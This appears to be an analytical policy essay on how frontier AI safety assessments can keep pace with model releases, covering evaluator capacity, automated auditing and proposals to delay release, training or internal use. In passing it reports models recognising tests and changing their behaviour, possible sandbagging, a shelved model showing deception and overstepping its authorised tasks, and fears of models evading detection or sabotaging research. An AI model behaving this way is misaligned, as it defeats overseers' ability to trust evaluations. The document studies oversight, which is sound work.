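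### What more teams can do

Hiring a second team does not shorten any one assessment if each team assesses a different model. Suppose an assessment takes 90 days, a new model is released every 73 days, and evaluators get each model a week before release. A single team finishes its first report 83 days after release. It therefore starts on the second model 17 days late and finishes that report 100 days after the model's release. The third report comes out 117 days after release, and the delay grows by 17 days with each further model.

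With two teams alternating, the delay stops growing and every report comes out 83 days after release. The second team roughly doubles the number of reports the organization can produce, but each one still appears ten days after the model's successor, and a third team would be mostly idle.

The number of teams needed is the length of an assessment divided by the time between models, rounded up. If each assessment takes 28 days, one team can keep up with a model line that has a new release every 73 days. In early 2026, Segreto counted a new flagship every eight days on average. Covering the industry at that pace would take four teams (28/8 = 3.5), or 14 if each assessment were a 112-day trial.

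Capacity limits the number of assessments. METR lists separate reports on only two models released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, although Anthropic and OpenAI released nine that year in the two main lines described earlier. METR also contributes to system cards, including by testing Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. More staff would allow more separate reports, which would be valuable even if none came out faster.

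Splitting the work on a single model between teams can shorten the assessment. If an assessment consists of four independent two-week parts, one team needs 56 days and four teams need 14. With seven days of early access and a 73-day gap between releases, the share of the gap covered by a finished assessment rises from 33% to 90%. However, the assessment can't be shorter than its longest indivisible part. If one of the four parts is an eight-week laboratory trial, four teams still need 56 days.

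### Automated testing

Automation shortens the parts of an assessment that people used to do one conversation at a time. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations per model. In each one, an AI model acted as the investigator, tried to provoke bad behavior, and scored the result. At half an hour each, a person would need 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, to do the same work.

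Anthropic also let the investigators choose their own directions. Twenty agents worked at once, a model read their findings and proposed twenty new lines of inquiry, and another twenty agents pursued them. After about fifty rounds, they had found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests to synthesize controlled substances, but occasionally complied if the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. A human team could have found this, but probably not as quickly.

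In the cover calculation, the savings matter most for assessments of medium length. Cutting 28 days of work to 14 raises cover from 71% to 90%, and a further cut to seven raises it to 100%. Cutting a 112-day trial by the same 14 days does not change cover, because the successor is still released before the trial ends.

One reason not to rely on automation alone is that automated tests cover only the settings somebody has built. Anthropic's main set of investigations used text conversations. In a small pilot, Anthropic let the investigator work with a model that operated a computer with a screen and mouse, and found misuse that was rare or absent in text, including a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so the gap had probably existed for at least one generation before anyone tested for it.

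People also have to read the transcripts, which takes time, though much less than producing them by hand. Several of Anthropic's findings came from staff who read the highest-scoring transcripts, partly because average scores can't distinguish frequent mild misbehavior from rare severe misbehavior. AISI also warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

A third problem is that models may easily recognize automated tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, tools that examine the model's internal workings found signs that it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure was 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little estimate of how this changes the model's behavior, so it's unclear how much to discount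 the results, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

Developers may also use a model to help test itself. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating it and to analyze the results. A misaligned model doing this work could influence the evidence about itself. Anthropic thought this risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams working to short deadlines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An older, well-understood model would be safer for this work but less capable.

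### Using what is already known

Partial re-assessment, in which the developer retests only what a change affects, also shortens the work, especially for small updates. If it cuts a 28-day assessment to 10 days, cover rises from 71% to 96%.

An evaluator can also ask the developer for information instead of running tests. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also had AI models review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers to an earlier questionnaire, so neither side had to start again. The answers depend on the developer's knowledge and honesty, but some cover matters, such as training methods, that outside testing would not reveal.

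Another approach is to draw a conclusion that will outlast the tested model. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to estimate an upper limit on the abilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months, then asked whether those abilities would be enough for two kinds of serious harm. The assessment was published on November 19, 2025, and was meant to remain relevant until about May 2026. In that time OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A report with a six-month horizon can be published three weeks late and still be useful for most of the period.

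This kind of conclusion has a weakness because it rests on a forecast. METR relied on experience with earlier systems and on the fairly regular growth in the length of tasks that models could complete. If progress accelerates, as Epoch AI found it had on several measures, the limit may be too low. METR also couldn't get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it harder to check whether the trend still holds. The approach suits models far below the danger level, because a moderate error in the forecast doesn't change the answer for them.

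Slow studies can contribute in the same way. AISI uses human studies to learn what level of ability would be worrying, then tracks that ability with cheaper automated tests. Suppose a laboratory trial shows that a model scoring 40% on an automated biology test gives novices no measurable help, while one scoring 70% helps them a great deal. Both models may be obsolete when the trial ends, but the evaluator can run the test on a new model in a day and see which of the two scores it is closer to, so the trial doesn't need to finish within 73 days.

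The new model may score well above both tested models, or reach the same score in a different way. AISI considers it an open question how far quick tests can replace slow ones. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the trial occasionally, preferably starting the next one before the last is out of date.

### Questions that need months

Some safety questions span several models. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior fairly easy to notice, and took that as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. It added that if later models showed much less misbehavior, it might become more worried, because they could have learned to evade detection. To tell whether models are behaving better or hiding their misbehavior, an evaluator has to know how the developer trains and monitors successive models. METR considers this impossible to establish in the usual pre-release tests, because it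 requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR has therefore also assessed companies over a period, in February and March 2026 and again from August to October. It proposes to study three subjects this way: incidents that developers find internally, whether internal AI agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up developers' research.

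Conclusions about a company can remain valid after it releases a new model. On November 5, METR published its estimate of how much AI research was speeding up inside Anthropic, four days before the release described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The estimate remained valid after the release because it described the company's pace of research up to October. But it was of little use to customers in judging whether the new model's safeguards would hold.

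Developers can also begin their own work earlier. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block the model's internal use. If outside evaluators received models when a company's staff did, which at Anthropic's recent pace is about two months before customers do, a 56-day assessment could finish by release. The evaluators would have to work with a version that might still change and repeat the tests most sensitive to late training. An 84-day trial would still finish almost a month after release, so the developer would have to decide whether to release the model without the trial's results.

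## Holding models back so that assessment can finish

If an assessment would not finish before release even with early access, its results can only arrive in time if the model is held back. In 2026 the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic each held models back, and several people proposed rules that would require developers to do so routinely. A delay can apply to training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. What evaluators gain depends on which of these is delayed, when the delay period starts, who checks compliance, and who can grant exceptions.

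### Delaying the release

The US government requested a limited preview of GPT-5.6, which delayed general release by 13 days. That is less than half the 28 days that are appropriate for most assessments under the EU's Code. METR had already published its conclusions when the delay began, and it isn't clear how much of the other testing in OpenAI's July system card took place during it.

The government also used export controls to delay the deployment of Claude Fable, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and later rolled it back for a period, so the controls may have interrupted the release rather than postponed it. When the post appeared, Anthropic had been voluntarily withholding another model, Claude Mythos, from the public for four months. That is long enough to run a 112-day human trial, though the time may not have been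 used for one.

*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government article by two members of Congress, describes a later executive order from President Trump that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Any 30 days include at least 20 weekdays, so this is about as long as the assessment in the EU's Code. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that wants to release sooner can decline.

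OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of a test result. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

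In April 2025 OpenAI had launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update although some of its expert testers had doubts, so test results seem to influence its release decisions more now. That inference rests on one case, though, and OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and that some launches slipped as a result. This may be why Claude Opus 5.5 still had no successor in early December. Unlike a fixed wait, a pause like this can't run out before the work is done. But Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough, and outsiders can check that much less easily than a date.

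Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The developer could still release the model unless the challenge succeeded in time, whereas a waiting period would hold the model back until the period ended.

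Verifiers would also report less often than developers release models. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would require each of the largest developers to hire a verifier to assess its safety framework and practices every six months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. At the pace of Anthropic's and OpenAI's main lines, two or three models would come out between assessments.

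Delaying a release makes its benefits arrive later, but the delay doesn't grow with each model. Suppose evaluators get seven days of early access and need 28, so the developer postpones every release by 21 days. Releases still come 73 days apart, because each one is equally late. Customers get each model three weeks later than they otherwise would, but every model comes with a finished assessment.

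The larger problem is that staff keep using the model during the delay. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. If Anthropic's staff get a model two months before customers do, a three-week hold on release extends the gap to almost three months. METR adds that even a model nobody uses can be dangerous, because someone could steal its weights.

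### Delaying the training

Delaying training also addresses theft, because a model can't be stolen before it exists. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

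Anthropic says the time is for protecting the next model's weights and improving its alignment. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and Constantin reports that more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior capability leads. Anthropic has restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

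Outside evaluators get no new model to test during such a delay, but they can build tasks for the next one and finish overdue work on the current one. If the next release slips by the full six weeks, a 73-day gap between releases becomes 115 days. An 84-day assessment with seven days of early access would then be available for the last third of the gap, instead of finishing after the next release.

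The delay does very little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from a model of how AI speeds up AI research, built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this model, a six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

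Amodei, on the other hand, calls the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since six weeks could matter to a company's market position while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The security and alignment teams also get the whole six weeks, even if the forecast barely changes.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an open-ended limit on training. Developers would agree not to train models below certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to pass a concrete milestone. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and that the limit wouldn't account for advances made after pretraining.

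In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover support the idea but prefer other proposals, partly because a developer could game the perplexity score. For example, a model trained never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. The limit would at least stop base models from improving while evaluators caught up, though better tools and further training could still put the evaluators' results out of date.

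### Delaying use inside the company

The remaining proposals would delay internal use of new models, and most of them focus on use in AI research. Developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pretraining delay, outlines a federal law that would limit the speed of this process. For an initial 60 to 90 days, no company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

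Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. Parekh says that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day period could grow over time.

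The commitment restricts what Anthropic does with a model for two weeks but doesn't require anyone to test it in that time. It doesn't delay release or other internal uses, so outside evaluators get no extra days before customers can use the model. Amodei made a similar point about pauses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, published in September. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, whereas today's models show plenty of them.

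Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang would start with 10 calendar days and might raise the number to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or swarms of agents, take longer to find.

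Changing even one of a model's weights changes its hash, so an auditor with access to the company's servers could check whether the model in use is the registered one, which outsiders can't do now.

Training wouldn't stop during Wang's wait. She argues that if it did, developers would pull out fewer checkpoints for testing, and improved methods would pile up unused until training resumed. But each further round of training creates a new checkpoint with its own waiting period. A developer that registered one every week would have one or two waiting at a time under a 10-day rule and about 13 under a 90-day rule. Testers couldn't fully assess each one, so they would have to do the slow work on one checkpoint and only quick comparisons on the others, and the developer would need to show that the differences didn't matter.

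Wang also allows an exception for urgent fixes. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained a patched version that could counter it, the auditor could release that checkpoint early, for that incident only. A legislative or standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision. OpenAI's remedy for GPT-4o in April 2025 wouldn't have needed an exception, since it restored an earlier version. A newly trained fix might have, and a 10-day wait would have been long for a product with 500 million weekly users. Anthropic's 14-day rule doesn't raise this problem, because the company can still give customers a new model.

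*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes the longest wait. It suggests that companies should use only AI that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research, partly to delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. On December 5, 2026, the cutoff would be March 5. The newest Opus available to customers by March 5 was Opus 4.6, four releases behind Opus 5.5.

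The table sets these rules against a 28-day assessment and an 84-day laboratory trial.

| Rule | What has to wait | When the clock starts | Who checks | Exceptions | Which assessments fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 days | Research to improve later models | End of training | Anthropic | Safety and security work | Neither |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | Research to improve later models | Presumably the end of training | Government or licensed testers | None named; an agency could lengthen the wait | 28 days; 84 days only under a 90-day wait |
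| Wang, 10 days rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Filing of the hash | An outside auditor | The auditor, for one checkpoint in an emergency | Neither at 10 days, both at 90 |
| Lifland and colleagues, nine months | AI research | End of training | Outside auditors | None named | Both |

A team that had everything ready could finish automated tests in fourteen days, but it wouldn't have time to follow up a worrying result by developing new attacks or running a human trial. Sixty days would leave a month after a 28-day assessment for the developer to fix faults and the evaluators to check the fixes.

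"End of training" is also imprecise, because developers keep training a model after the main run. If the clock started after the main run, the 14-day wait could end before the model had learned to refuse anything, and the tests of its behavior would be out of date. If the clock started at the final checkpoint, evaluators would have the right model, but the developer could put off calling a checkpoint final while staff used a nearly identical one. Wang's rule avoids some of this by covering a whole family of models once any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty.

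Someone also has to distinguish AI research from other uses of a model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would have to classify the interactions in which AI is automating research. This would be harder under Anthropic's rule, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Wang's rule is the easiest to enforce because it forbids everything except safety testing, but developers would also give up the most under it for that reason.

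### A date or a safety case

Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Developers would usually show such improvements with a safety case. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against relying on safety cases. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects the strong pressure to continue to lead auditors to approve weak arguments, which would give dangerous development official approval. Developers might also avoid tests that could make their models look bad.

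Westover prefers a date-based stopgap, such as a rule that no company may use AI from the past six months for AI research. An auditor can apply such a rule without deciding whether a model is safe. However, the wait ends on the same day whatever the testers find. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests and OpenAI shelved it, but a 14-day wait alone would have expired despite the failure.

A rule could set both a minimum wait and a safety standard that the model has to meet before the wait ends. Amodei's outline contains the parts for such a rule, combining the waiting period with mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, internal use and training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how officials use it, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle close cases.

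### How much time a wait buys

During a 14-day wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, so research is set back by less than 14 days. How much they lose depends on how far behind that model is. At Anthropic's recent pace of perhaps 30 points a year on the Epoch index, a model 14 days old is about 1 point behind the newest, and one nine months old is about 22 points behind. Anthropic's public models lag its internal ones by about 60 days, so a 60-day wait would leave its researchers working with AI about as capable as what its customers have.

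The delays can still add up, since each slightly slower step postpones the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland gets similar results for two earlier milestones. In his median estimates, a 60-to-90-day wait postpones AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He calls his assumptions generous, since they apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027.

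These forecasts come from one model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that the proposed waits would fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing at the rate between Gould and Bostock's two figures, gaining one extra year would take a wait of about six months, the same length as Westover's stopgap.

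The mathematician Olle Häggström does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model that Anthropic can't stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which he considers absurdly little when the company could stop altogether. His calculation overstates the delay by assuming that research halts during each wait, and understates it by leaving out how delays compound.

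A 60-day wait that let evaluators finish a 28-day assessment before staff used a model for AI research would be worth having even if it didn't delay superintelligence at all. The forecasts are relevant to a different purpose of waiting, which is to give everyone more time to learn how to make much more capable models safe.

### What rivals do in the meantime

A delay long enough to matter gives competitors time to catch up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Amodei's choice of 14 days for Anthropic and 60 to 90 for everyone reflects the same pressure. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should take any chance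 to delay, whether or not its rivals follow.

Companies can't simply agree on a longer wait, because some forms of coordination are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". A law solves this among American companies but doesn't hold back Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. Gould and Bostock's four-month delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that if Chinese developers were not delayed. On the same rough extrapolation as before, the nine-month lag would mean a delay of about a year and a half, more than the whole lead.

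Supporters of pacing reply that it would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have less American work to copy. According to Lifland and colleagues, Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models (training their own on the outputs) and on stealing weights and methods. The dispute depends on how much they would slow, which is hard to measure while American models keep improving.

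Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. The United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. As AI takes over more research, more computing power means more researchers and more parallel experiments, so a country with far more of it could tolerate losing a few months. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its computing power when American companies can't, or a collapse of export controls. Amodei's answer also relies on export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and believes the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

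Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would probably need an international agreement, not just domestic rules, because it would take many years of slowdown, much longer than any American lead. But the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He would rather governments choose a speed and adjust it.

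These arguments are much weaker against the short waits that assessments need. Delaying a release by three weeks doesn't stop research and gives a rival at most three weeks in the market. The financial cost to Anthropic seems bearable so far. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delays, although other news may have contributed.

Making AI research wait also doesn't keep existing models from customers, so it could postpone only the benefits of future models. Another proposal, from Lifland and colleagues, would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, on serving outside customers. This would leave less for research and could increase the benefits people get now.

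### Evaluators who are already inside

A company doesn't need to hold a model back for evaluators who work inside the company while it trains the model. In September, Amodei called for teams of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and the way the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. These evaluators could also verify that a company is holding a model back, since they can see whether staff are using a model they promised not to use.

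The access terms differ between the two companies that have published them:

- Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.
- OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

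METR can probably follow a question further at Anthropic, because its work there doesn't have to fit a scope agreed in advance. OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders four views of the company, which may catch more kinds of problems but could leave gaps between the scopes. Publication delays also matter. If a developer releases a model every 35 days, a finished report that waits three weeks to be published misses more than half of the model's time as the newest.

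Residents can start well before the model is finished. They can see what a developer rewards during training, build tests for the behavior those rewards might produce, and try the tests on checkpoints. Some of the slow preparation is then done by the time staff get the finished model, which leaves more of the time before release for testing.

Six people still couldn't run a laboratory trial alongside their other work, and most of their access is for examining how the company behaves, not for testing each model in depth. Because Anthropic releases models in several lines, they would have to choose which ones to test.

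Resident evaluators also can't stop a release. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can punish the bank, but METR is a nonprofit that depends on the companies for access. If a resident found a serious problem a week before release, Anthropic or OpenAI would decide whether to wait. Amodei's proposed law would give that decision to the government, with the residents supplying much of the evidence. Until Congress passes something like it, an evaluator who needs three more weeks has to persuade the developer to wait.
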